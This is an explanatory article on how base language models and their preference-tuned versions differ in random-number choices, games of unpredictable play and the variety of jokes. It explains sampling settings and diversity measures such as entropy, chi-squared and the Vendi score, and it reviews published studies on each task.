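# Base models and preference-tuned models compared on randomness, jokes, poems and stories

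## Base models, tuned models and how variety is measured

A base model is a large language model trained only to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Almost every chatbot begins as one. Its developers then train it further to follow requests and give answers that people rate highly, which produces a tuned model. Tuned models do better on most standard tests, but several studies have found that base models do better on tasks that call for unpredictable or varied output, such as picking random numbers or writing jokes, poems and stories. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared one base model with four tuned versions of it, and the base model did best at picking a random number, playing rock-paper-scissors and writing original poems.

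### From base model to chat model

A base model continues the document that its prompt seems to belong to. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3, a base model, was trained to predict the next word. When OpenAI gave it the line "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", GPT-3 wrote four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This was a reasonable continuation, because a page that opens with such a line could easily be a list of exercises. InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3, responded to the same prompt by starting to tell the story of people going to the moon. Anyone who wants a joke from a base model therefore has to write the start of a document in which a joke comes next.

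The usual order of training goes back to InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Pretraining on raw text produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example answers, which human labelers wrote for InstructGPT. Preference tuning follows. People, or now often another model, judge which of several answers is better, and training makes the preferred answers more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with a separate reward model, which is trained to predict the judgements and then scores the language model's answers during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

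Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass tests. Olmo 3, an openly released model family, went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows Olmo 3 from checkpoint to checkpoint, along with some versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Other recipes are more complicated. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, with SFT and then reinforcement learning, before training a single model to imitate all the experts. Comparing only a base model with a finished chat model therefore can't show which of these steps caused a difference between them.

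The word "base" is also used more loosely than it once was. Developers typically add instruction data in the later phases of pretraining, as VentureBeat noted when the US company Arcee AI released a large model called Trinity. Arcee published two base versions. One came from the end of pretraining, after 17 trillion tokens of text. The other, TrueBase, came from an earlier point, after 10 trillion tokens, and had not been trained on any instruction data. A base model trained on a lot of chat-like text should be closer to its tuned version, so including such text probably shrinks the measured gaps, if it has any effect.

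### How text comes out of a model

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Suppose the text is "My favourite animal is the" and only four continuations are possible: *dog* at 50%, *cat* at 30%, *horse* at 15% and *axolotl* at 5%. If the program uses these probabilities unchanged, one text in twenty, on average, will continue with *axolotl*.

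Temperature raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ before the draw, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, dog rises to 68% and axolotl drops below 1%. At 2, dog falls to 38% and axolotl rises to 12%. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least $p$ and discards the rest. With $p = 0.9$, dog and cat reach 80%, horse takes the total to 95%, and axolotl is discarded.

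Researchers often use temperature and top-p together. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95. In the animal example, the axolotl would never appear at those settings, however many texts one drew. Variety therefore always depends on both the model and its sampling settings.

### Four qualities that go by one name

People use "diversity" and "creativity" for at least four different things. *Unpredictability* is how hard the next output is to guess, even for someone who knows the model's habits. Asking for random numbers tests this directly. If a model's choice of a whole number from 0 to 10 is perfectly random, an observer has a one-in-eleven chance of guessing it. *Variety* is how much the outputs to the same prompt differ from one another, which can be measured by requesting a joke a hundred times and counting the different jokes. *Originality* is how new or unexpected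 judges find a single output, so a surprising poem about coffee counts as original even if the model never writes another. *Quality* is how good the output is, which may mean correct, well made or enjoyable, depending on the task.

Output can have one of variety, unpredictability, originality and quality without another. Dealing out a shuffled pack of cards produces perfect variety, but anyone who has seen the first fifty-one cards can predict the last. Coin tosses are unpredictable but not original. A program that prints the same startling poem every time has originality without variety. Strings of random letters are extremely varied but worthless, while a good answer to "what is seven times eight?" should be the same every time.

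So researchers have to choose what to ask their judges. West and Potts had people compare poems for originality, pleasantness and preference in separate tasks, so that one question wouldn't influence the answer to another. Asking only which poem was better would have mixed these judgments.

### The measures

Take ten answers to one prompt. Seven are identical, and three others appear once each, so the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

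The **share of duplicates** is the fraction of outputs that repeat an earlier one. It is easy to understand, but it rises with the number of samples, so two figures are comparable only at the same sample size. If a model can tell only four jokes and all four have appeared, 60% of its outputs will be duplicates after ten requests and 96% after a hundred.

The **effective number** starts from the chance that two random draws from these shares give the same answer:

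$$0.7^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.52$$

If $N$ answers were all equally frequent, that chance would be $1/N$. Setting $1/N = 0.52$ gives $N \approx 1.9$. The ten outputs contain four different answers but repeat themselves about as much as a model with two. (The sum also counts each answer as matching itself. Leave those matches out and 21 of the 45 pairs agree, or 0.47; with hundreds of outputs the difference hardly matters.)

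**Entropy** measures uncertainty about the next answer: $H = -\sum p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$. It is zero when every answer is the same and 2 bits when four answers are equally common. The example has an entropy of 1.36 bits. One can compute entropy from finished outputs or from the model's next-token probabilities, and the two values can differ because a model may put some of its probability on tokens that aren't valid answers.

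Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives another effective number, 2.6 in the example. This is larger than 1.9 because the 1.9 comes from squaring the shares, which gives the common answer more weight. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) arranges such figures in a family by their *order*. A low order gives more weight to rare items, while the infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates. For the ten answers, order 0 gives 4 (a plain count), order 1 gives 2.6, order 2 gives 1.9 and infinite order gives 1.4. Unless an order is given, "effective number" means the order-2 figure.

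**Chi-squared distance from uniform** suits tasks where the right distribution is known in advance. It compares how often each option came up, $O_i$, with how often it should have, $E_i$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

If the four answers were the only ones allowed, each should appear an average of 2.5 times in ten draws, and the sum is 10.8. Twice as many draws in the same proportions would give 21.6, so this measure also depends on sample size. West and Potts therefore collected 1,500 valid numbers from each model. They compared these with the output of an ordinary random-number function, because even fair draws aren't perfectly even.

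All of this assumes we can tell whether two outputs are the same, but two stories almost never match word for word, even when they have the same plot. **Embedding distance** compares their meanings instead. A second model turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding), and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts have nothing in common. Embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of outputs.

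Averages of this kind flatten out. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, show that average dissimilarity gets less and less responsive as variety grows. Divide a sample evenly among completely unlike kinds, and it goes from 0.5 with two kinds to 0.75 with four and only 0.875 with eight. Their own **Vendi score** doubles each time. To compute it for $n$ outputs, fill an $n \times n$ table with the similarity of every pair, divide the table by $n$, find its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ (which are never negative and add up to 1), and take

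$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The score is 1 when all outputs are identical and $n$ when no two have anything in common. If similarity can only be 1 or 0, the ten answers score 2.6, the same as the order-1 figure above. Unlike that figure, the score can also reflect partial similarity. Two jokes with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1 and count as about 1.4 jokes.

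Neither measure accounts for quality, and Friedman and Dieng advise using theirs alongside one that does. The two measures also don't provide independent evidence when they share an embedding, as Karouzos and colleagues point out about their own results. In their data, variety measured by counting distinct word sequences mostly held steady or rose during tuning, while variety of meaning fell. Saying that a model became "less diverse" is therefore almost useless without naming the measure.

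There is also some doubt about how well embedding distance measures variety. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections in which they controlled the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, and how far apart the categories were. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three. Their collections held 10,000 items each, compared with sixteen outputs per prompt in the Olmo 3 study, so the ranking may not carry over to such small sets. The result is still a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from small differences in embedding distance.

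### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The base and tuned models have to share the same pretrained weights. Otherwise a difference in variety might come from their size or pretraining data. West and Potts used only Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters). The tuned versions were Meta's own and three made with Tulu, an open recipe: one with SFT, one with DPO and one with the full recipe, including reinforcement learning.

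The two kinds of model need equivalent prompts, which are harder to write than identical ones. A tuned model is prompted through a chat template, a set of fixed markers around the user's message and the model's reply, while a base model is prompted with plain text. West and Potts used the recommended format for each model and note that the wording for the base model may differ slightly, because it often needs more context than a bare command. They also gave Meta's tuned model an opening line describing it as an expert at following human instructions. These differences in prompts could in principle account for some of the measured gap.

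Sampling settings also have to be comparable. Karouzos and colleagues used the same top-p and a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although the recommended temperature for the Olmo 3 base model is 1.0. The lower temperature probably reduced the base model's variety, so the results, if anything, understate how much more varied it was than the tuned models.

A comparison should treat failed outputs from base and tuned models the same way, because every measure of variety above counts garbage as variety. West and Potts threw out responses that didn't fit the task and kept sampling until each model had enough valid ones. Their filter checks only form, so a bad poem passes if it has four lines. A stricter filter that keeps only correct or good outputs can change the result.

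### Which base models outsiders can test

This comparison requires a base model that outsiders can run. As of late 2026, they can run the base versions of Llama 3.1 and of Olmo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from every training stage. Newer and larger options include both base versions of Arcee AI's Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters. Arcee AI intends one of them, TrueBase, for research and offers it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. DeepSeek lists a base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, for download.

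None of these is the base version of a current frontier model. DeepSeek's V4 family comes nearest, but DeepSeek says in the model card only that it narrows the gap to the leading closed models. None of the four families belongs to the GPT, Claude or Gemini lines, and the detailed comparisons by West and Potts and by Karouzos and colleagues used models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. When a developer keeps the base checkpoint private, outsiders can measure how repetitive the chat model is but can't work out how much of the repetition came from tuning.

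## Random numbers and games of unpredictable play

Researchers asked language models for random numbers before anyone used the task to compare base models with tuned ones. In 2023 Hopkins, Renda and Carbin found that models chose some numbers more often than others. In 2024 Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked models for coin flips and found that they tended to avoid repeats. According to West and Potts, both groups noticed an effect of tuning, but neither set out to measure it. West and Potts designed their own experiments to do so.

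### One number at a time

In the first task, West and Potts asked each model for a single random integer from 0 to 10. They collected 1,500 answers per model, so a fair process would produce each number about 136 times.

The tuned models gave 7 far too often. Llama-Instruct, Meta's own version, gave it most of the time, while Tulu-SFT was the closest to uniform of the four tuned models. The base models spread their answers much more evenly, though still less evenly than an ordinary random-number function. The tuned models' chi-squared distances from uniform were roughly ten or more times those of the base models.

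For fair draws from eleven options, chi-squared averages 10. A model that picked 7 a fifth of the time, and every other number 8% of the time, would score about 216 on 1,500 draws, although most of its histogram would look flat. If it picked 7 half the time, it would score over 3,000. A tenfold gap is therefore roughly the difference between a visible preference for one number and an extreme one.

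People also favour 7. William Simon reported a "blue seven phenomenon" in 1971, after asking college students for a number and a colour, and John Trueman tested how robust it was in 1979. Language models could easily pick up this preference during pretraining, because they learn from human-written text. The results fit this explanation, since 7 was also the base models' most common answer, though by a much smaller margin than for the tuned models. Tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

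Every 70-billion-parameter model, including the base model, was further from uniform than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. The tuned 8B models remained less uniform than the base model even when West and Potts raised the sampling temperature to add entropy.

### Ten numbers in a row

In a second task, the models had to write ten random numbers in one reply. The numbers already written are part of the model's input, so it can compensate for an early run of 7s. All the models' overall frequencies were more even than in the first task. The table gives the chi-squared distance from uniform for the pooled numbers, where lower is more even.

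| Size | Base | Tulu-SFT | Tulu-DPO | Tulu-Full | Llama-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 13.9 | 52.3 | 100.8 | 129.1 | 115.1 |
| 70B | 29.2 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 43.6 |

At 8B, the base model's frequencies are by far the most even. Its score of 13.9 is not unusual for fair draws, which score above 18.3 about one time in twenty. But at 70B, the base model's frequencies are less even than those of all three Tulu versions, and only Llama-Instruct does worse. This is the only result in the number experiments that goes against the base model.

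It counts for less than it seems to, because a model can get even frequencies simply by never repeating itself. A list of ten different numbers from 0 to 10 leaves out only one, so every such list is nearly level. Fair draws don't behave like this. The average number of different values in ten fair draws from eleven options is

$$11\left(1-\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^{10}\right)\approx 6.8,$$

which leaves about 3.2 repeats. The chance of no repeats at all is

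$$\frac{11\times 10\times 9\times\cdots\times 2}{11^{10}}\approx 0.0015,$$

or one list in 650. West and Potts counted the repeats in every list. At both sizes the base model's commonest count was three, the same as for fair draws. For every tuned model the commonest count was zero.

Someone who knows that a model avoids repeats can exploit the habit. If the model is choosing from eleven numbers and has already given nine different ones, only two candidates remain for the tenth, so a guess is right half the time, compared with one time in eleven for fair draws. Psychologists had established by the early 1970s that people also avoid repeats when they invent random sequences.

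West and Potts also plotted how often each number appeared at each place in the list. The place made little difference for the base model and Tulu-SFT, but a lot for Tulu-DPO, Tulu-Full and Llama-Instruct. For those three, an observer could guess a number better than chance just by knowing its place. Totals over the whole list don't show this pattern. The base model's 29.2 is still a failing, because it favoured some numbers more than chance would explain, but its individual lists looked much more like the output of a random process.

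Like Llama, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tends to avoid repeats. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked it for one digit at a time and included all its previous answers in the prompt. The overall frequencies were reasonably close to uniform, but the model tended to jump away from its previous answer. When the prompt included only the last answer, the model mostly alternated between 7 and either 1 or 2. When the researchers asked for 1,024 numbers in a single reply, the values sometimes repeated in a cycle of ten. They ran these tests only on tuned models.

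### Games against an opponent who knows the odds

Hardly anyone needs a language model to produce a random digit, since a line of code does it better, but in some games a player who can't choose randomly can lose because of it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same move loses to anyone who notices. Game theorists call a fixed plan like this a pure strategy. A mixed strategy chooses among several plans at random, with set probabilities. The best mixed strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each move with probability one third, because no opponent can beat that on average, even one who knows the probabilities.

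West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors. The prompt explained the game, listed the rounds so far and asked for the next move. The models played at temperature 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens. Their opponent was a program with access to each model's next-token probabilities. Before each round, the program added up the probabilities of the tokens that could begin each move's name, then played the move that beats the model's most likely one. West and Potts call this opponent greedy because its strategy doesn't plan beyond the current round.

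Suppose a model has a 50% chance of playing rock, 30% of playing paper and 20% of playing scissors. The program plays paper. The model then loses 50% of the time, ties 30% and wins 20%, for a net score (wins minus losses) of −30. Its "determinism", the probability of its most likely move, is 0.5. The minimum possible determinism is one third, and the maximum is 1, when the model's next move is certain.

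Hide and seek works similarly. The model chooses a hiding place each round, and the program searches the place the model is most likely to have chosen. With seven hiding places, a perfectly random hider would be found one time in seven, for a net score of 71.4.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
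| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model has the best net score in every column, but its lead varies widely. In hide and seek, it is more than 40 points ahead of the best of the tuned models at both sizes. The program found the 70B base model in 24.5% of rounds, Tulu-SFT in 46.9% and Llama-Instruct in 69.0%.

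In rock-paper-scissors, Tulu-SFT's net score comes within 4 points of the base model's at 8B and within 7 at 70B. The 70B gap overstates the difference in unpredictability. A model loses a round when it makes the move the program expected, so its loss rate measures how often the program guessed correctly. At 70B, the base model lost 49.4% of its rounds and Tulu-SFT lost 47.7%, so Tulu-SFT was at least as hard to guess. The base model had the better net score because it won 34.4% of its rounds, compared with 26.4% for Tulu-SFT. When it didn't make the expected move, it more often happened to make the one that beat the program, which has little to do with being unpredictable.

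No base model comes close to ideal play in rock-paper-scissors either. The base models usually had a determinism of about 0.5, well above the ideal of one third, and they lost nearly half their rounds. But every tuned model was more deterministic in some rounds than the base models ever were, and the 70B Llama-Instruct occasionally put almost all its probability on one move. The tuned models also became more deterministic after a win or a tie than after a loss, much as people grow more confident after a good result. The base models did not show this pattern consistently.

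The program estimated the odds only approximately, from the first token of a reply, while the researchers read the actual move from the generated text. If base models often began their replies in some unexpected way, the program would have predicted their moves badly and made them look more random than they were. A large error of this kind seems unlikely, because the loss rates of 48% and 49% are about what one would expect from a determinism near 0.5.

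This opponent is also unusually well informed. A person playing against a chat model would have to work out its habits from past rounds, so these scores are close to the worst case.

West and Potts also plotted the results against scores on a leaderboard of standard tests, and found that models with higher leaderboard scores tended to do worse at the random-number and game tasks. They suggest a possible trade-off between the two sets of skills. But all ten models in the plot come from Llama 3.1, and the tuned ones score higher on the leaderboard almost by design, so the correlation adds little to the comparison between base and tuned models.

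### Base models from other families

Several studies from 2026 looked for the same difference elsewhere. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares how base models and their instruction-tuned versions choose numbers. In all 15 usable pairs, the tuned model's answers were less evenly distributed. The tuned models also tended to favour the same numbers. When they were asked for a number from 1 to 10, 7 was the most common answer in 28 of 33 combinations of model and test condition. For 1 to 5, 3 was the most common in 30 of 33. They agreed less on numbers from 1 to 100, where 42 was the most frequent favourite.

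Gu and colleagues asked models for a digit from 0 to 9, with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and read the probabilities for the first token of the answer, which avoids sampling noise. The base version of Olmo 3 7B gave no digit more than 13.6% or less than 5.7%. Olmo 3 7B Think, the version trained to reason, put 69.4% on the digit 3 and another 15.5% on 7. The effective number of digits fell from 9.3 to 1.9. For Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, it fell from 9.2 to 1.9. These figures count only the probability that each model placed on digits, so a base model isn't penalised if it was likely to write something else. The difference is still very large, and it appears in two families unrelated to Llama. The Olmo result also shows that the favourite digit doesn't have to be 7.

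It is less clear which training stage removes the randomness. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) follows 15 random tasks through four checkpoints each of Tulu 3 and OLMo 2: base, SFT, DPO and the final model. For every task it uses 100 different openings, from a playful drum roll to a formal announcement of a calculation, and collects 2,000 valid answers for each. The models' preferred answers changed most during SFT, and probability continued to concentrate on fewer answers at each later stage. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also finds that models get worse at sampling with every stage. The tuned models could still describe the right distribution when asked, so they seem to have kept the knowledge but lost the ability to apply it when giving one answer at a time.

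The three Tulu models are successive stages of one training recipe, so reading down the table shows how the scores change at each stage. The games differ in how much each stage lowers the score. In hide and seek, the largest drop comes with SFT, from 51.0 to 6.2 at 70B. In rock-paper-scissors, SFT lowers the score by only a few points, and DPO lowers it more.

In a related experiment that didn't mention randomness, Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 prompts asking for one member of a category, such as a tree or a tool. Any valid answer would do, but the models' answers varied little. Across all the models, 95% of the trees were oaks and 95% of the tools were hammers. When asked just to pick a word, they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. In twenty categories with comparable data from people, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, compared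 with 36% of people's first responses.

Most of the 105 models were tuned, but Parikh also ran open checkpoints from several training pipelines. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, entropy averaged 3.19 bits per category in the base model, 1.35 after SFT, 1.15 after DPO and 1.09 after reinforcement learning. This is roughly equivalent to going from nine equally common answers to two and a half after SFT, and to two by the end. Tulu 3 8B lost less entropy. It fell from 3.92 bits to 2.93 after SFT and then changed little. Its true loss may be larger, because entropy measured from twenty samples per prompt can't exceed 4.3 bits.

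The entropy figures probably overstate the base models' variety, since some of it will come from failures to answer the question. Parikh therefore took the six or so most popular answers in each category and checked which one each base model gave the highest probability. That answer was the overall favourite in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. SFT did not raise that share. As with the number 7, the base models already leaned towards the usual answer but gave it less often.

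"Serendipity" is an exception to this pattern. The Olmo 3.1 base model never produced it in 199 valid answers to the request for a word. It was the most common answer after SFT, at 14%, then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. So one stage of tuning can apparently introduce a favourite answer, and later stages can mostly remove it.

### How chat models do in 2026

Researchers can test the newest closed models only as finished products. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, none of which was a base model. Each model had to draw values from 15 distributions, including a biased coin, the bell curve and some much less familiar ones. It first gave 1,000 values in one reply, then answered 1,000 separate requests for a single value. A model passed if a statistical test could not distinguish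 its values from correct ones.

When models gave all their samples in one reply, the median model passed 7% of the distributions (one of fifteen), and the best, GPT-4o, passed 40%. When each sample came from a separate request, ten of the eleven models passed none of the distributions, while Llama 4 Scout passed the biased coin.

The coin was supposed to come up 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest. With separate requests, six of the eleven models ended up about as far from this target as a program that always returns 1. Most tasks require a model to pick the most likely answer reliably, but here it should return 0 three times in ten. The lists of ten numbers showed a similar difference between the two methods. Models can balance their answers when they can see the earlier ones, but separate requests tend to produce the same answer each time.

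Models also gave skewed results in more practical tasks, even when explicitly told to spread their choices evenly. Zhao and colleagues asked for medical multiple-choice questions with the correct answer spread evenly over the four positions. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, put the correct answer at C in 54.6% of questions and at A in 4.5%. When asked to describe people in coats, with seven colours equally common, Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green.

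Gu and colleagues built a game in which a model guards four servers but can inspect only one per request. An attacker studies the model's habits and targets the server it inspects least. The best policy is to inspect all four equally often, which holds the attacker to a 75% success rate. Over 1,024 separate requests, the attacker could have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time against three Gemini models, the newest of them Gemini 3.5 Flash. The upper figure means that the model inspected one of the servers about once in the whole run. The prompt had told the models to inspect the servers equally often, so their mistake was entirely in carrying out the strategy.

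Small changes to a prompt can change which option a model favours, or even remove the preference. Gu and colleagues asked Qwen and Gemini models to choose among *left*, *right*, *up*, *down* and *fire*, and the preference shifted from *up* to *left* and *right* when they reordered the list. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports an even larger effect from changing the prompt's language. Kimi-k2.5, a Chinese chat model, chose almost uniformly among the integers from −10 to 10 when the prompt was in English, but its choices collapsed completely when the prompt was in Chinese. Most of the models in that test favoured ±3 and ±7. The reported comparisons are between chat models and between languages, and none compares a base model with its tuned version. They show that one prompt is not enough to judge whether a model is random.

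### Reasoning, algorithms and tools

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this does not by itself make their choices random. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, models reasoned correctly about what a uniform distribution is and then gave the usual favourites. One summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning described a call to an imaginary random-number function and reported that it had returned 3, but the model answered 8. Turning the reasoning off was no better. Without it, Qwen3-8B gave 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100.

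Reasoning seems to do some harm to one-word answers. Parikh compared 25 models with reasoning on and off, and 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. Parikh measured how surprising a model's answers would be to someone who knew everyone else's. The average fell from 2.10 bits without reasoning to 1.54 with it, where a one-bit drop would mean the answers were twice as common in the rest of the field.

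Reasoning helps much more when the model has an algorithm to follow. A pseudo-random number generator is a fixed procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into numbers that look random. Gu and colleagues put the code for one into the prompt, with a new seed each time, and had the models work through it without running any code. Qwen3-1.7B got the right digit only 21.3% of the time, but the 4-billion-parameter version was right 92.6% of the time, Qwen3-8B 97.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%. The resulting digits were close to uniform.

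However, all the randomness in that experiment came from the seeds. When the models were asked to choose their own seeds, they favoured certain ones, and the bias returned. The method also failed for draws from a bell curve, which need a second random number, because the generator's internal state had by then become very large and the models made mistakes multiplying it. Larger models were good at turning a random number that someone else supplied into a colour or a direction.

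The more obvious remedy is to let the model run code. The Gemini models wrote a short Python script that called the standard random-integer function, but separate requests kept returning the same result. The scripts set no seed, and the environment that ran them probably used the same fixed seed each time. Telling the models to seed the generator from the current time solved this for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the seeding line, and requests that arrived at almost the same moment could still cluster on certain numbers. Gu and colleagues did not test any of this on base models. They suggest an external sampler that keeps its state between requests, so that the model never has to supply any randomness.

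## Repeated jokes

Repeated jokes are harder to count than repeated digits, because the same joke can be worded differently. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked ChatGPT for a joke roughly 1,000 times and found that over 90% of the replies were the same 25 jokes. They suspected that the jokes came from its training data, or even from a list written into the software.

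### How 1,008 jokes became 25

Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke in ten different wordings, such as "I would love to hear a joke". They began a new conversation for each request, so ChatGPT's earlier jokes were not in its context. OpenAI had no official API for ChatGPT yet, so they used the public chat service, which accepted at most 74 prompts an hour. They collected the jokes from 22 to 31 January 2023 and ran follow-up tests, in which ChatGPT explained and classified jokes, until 1 March. Nearly every reply contained exactly one joke. Only "do you know any good jokes?" produced several at once, which brought the total to 1,008.

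The amount of repetition depends on what counts as the same joke. Removing exact duplicates left 348 different replies, so by the strictest standard 65% of the replies repeated an earlier one. Many of the 348 differed only in an opening such as "How about this one" or in their line breaks. Without those differences 128 remained, and the share of duplicates rose to 87%. Finally, Jentzsch and Kersting merged rewordings of the same pun. In one reply a bicycle fell over because it was two-tired, and in another it couldn't stand up by itself for the same reason. This left 25 top jokes, which covered 917 of the 1,008. (The counts in their printed list add up to 920, a difference too small to matter here.)

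| Set-up | Punchline | Times told |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the scarecrow win an award? | He was outstanding in his field. | 140 |
| Why did the tomato turn red? | It saw the salad dressing. | 122 |
| Why was the math book sad? | It had too many problems. | 121 |
| Why don't scientists trust atoms? | They make up everything. | 119 |
| Why did the cookie go to the doctor? | It was feeling crumbly. | 79 |

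These five jokes are enough to put a ceiling on the effective number. The chance that two random draws give the same one of the five is

$$\frac{140^2+122^2+121^2+119^2+79^2}{1008^2}\approx 0.068$$

Matches between other jokes can only raise that chance, so the effective number is at most about 14.6. Including the other twenty jokes on the list lowers it to 13. At these rates, someone who asked for a joke in five separate conversations would have had about a 55% chance of hearing a repeat.

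All 25 jokes were already on the web in the same words, and all but one of the 1,008 replies were a question and an answer. Of the 99 replies that didn't match a top joke, about half were altered versions of one. In one, a physics book replaced the math book, which weakens the joke but doesn't ruin it. Another combined a joke about a man who puts his money in the freezer with one about a man who puts his watch in the blender, so that the man blends his money to "make time fly", which makes no sense.

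The counts are too uneven to come from a program picking at random from a built-in list. Such a program would have told each of the 25 jokes about 37 times, but ChatGPT's counts ranged from 5 to 140. Jentzsch and Kersting concluded that ChatGPT had probably memorised the jokes in training, perhaps during RLHF.

### The missing base model

They could not check that guess because they did not test a base model. The scarecrow and atom jokes are common on the web, so a base model would probably favour them too, just as base models favour the number 7. It is still unclear how much more often ChatGPT told these jokes than its own base model would have.

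Jentzsch and Kersting planned to repeat the test on two base models, LLaMA and GPT-NeoX. Neither shared ChatGPT's pretrained weights, so the comparison would not have been fair. Even a comparison with ChatGPT's own base model would not have isolated the effect of preference tuning, because SFT alone also reduces variety. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) found this with other open-ended prompts in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*.

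Temperature is another unknown, since users of the chat service couldn't set it. As a rough estimate, if each joke were a single token, halving the temperature would square every joke's share before rescaling, and the effective number would fall from 13 to less than 6 without any change to the model. The figure of 13 therefore describes ChatGPT as OpenAI ran it that month, and an unknown part of the repetition is due to the sampling settings.

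### Joke tests since 2023

Few researchers seem to have compared base and tuned models on how often they repeat jokes. West and Potts used poems for their creative task. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested jokes, but only on tuned models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Their comparison of a base model with its tuned versions used poems. A diagram at the start of the paper shows a base model with four coffee jokes to choose from and a tuned model that always tells the first. The diagram reports no measurements. It illustrates their theory that typicality bias, the preference of human raters for familiar text, narrows a model's output.

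Their joke experiment is still useful, because it shows how much wider a range of jokes the tuned models could tell than they usually did. Zhang and colleagues took 100 topics from a Reddit forum for dad jokes and collected 30 jokes on each, with prompts such as "Write me a joke about an octopus". Embedding distance, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 30.0 when the models told one joke per request and 39.9 when the prompt also told them to think step by step. It rose to 58.8 when the models wrote five jokes per request. The paper's proposed method, which also asks for a probability beside each of the five jokes, raised it only a little further, to 62.5.

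A model that can see its earlier jokes tends to avoid repeating them, as the tuned models did in their lists of ten numbers, but that can't account for the whole rise. Thirty jokes make 435 pairs, and only 60 of those come from the same list of five. If the jokes within each list had nothing in common, and jokes from different lists were as similar as the single jokes had been, the average would be about 40. It was 58.8, so jokes from different lists must also have been much less alike than the single jokes. The models could evidently tell many more jokes about an octopus than they did when asked for a single joke.

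Thirty annotators also saw the difference when they rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and they agreed closely with one another. Jokes told one at a time averaged 1.83, jokes from lists 2.93, and jokes from lists with probabilities 3.01. The ratings also show that embedding distances aren't comparable between different kinds of text. Stories written one at a time had a lower embedding distance than jokes, 22.2 against 30.0, yet the annotators rated the stories as much more varied, 2.74 against 1.83. Part of the disagreement may be because the annotators used a different definition of variety for each kind of text.

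*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) seems to show the opposite, but it most likely compares a chat model with a further-trained version of that model. The model it calls "base" responds to "Tell me a joke" with mainly one type of joke. The fine-tuned version gives more variety but consistently stops after the set-up, without a punchline. When asked how it is, the "base" model gives a polite answer that avoids claiming human emotions, as a chat model would.

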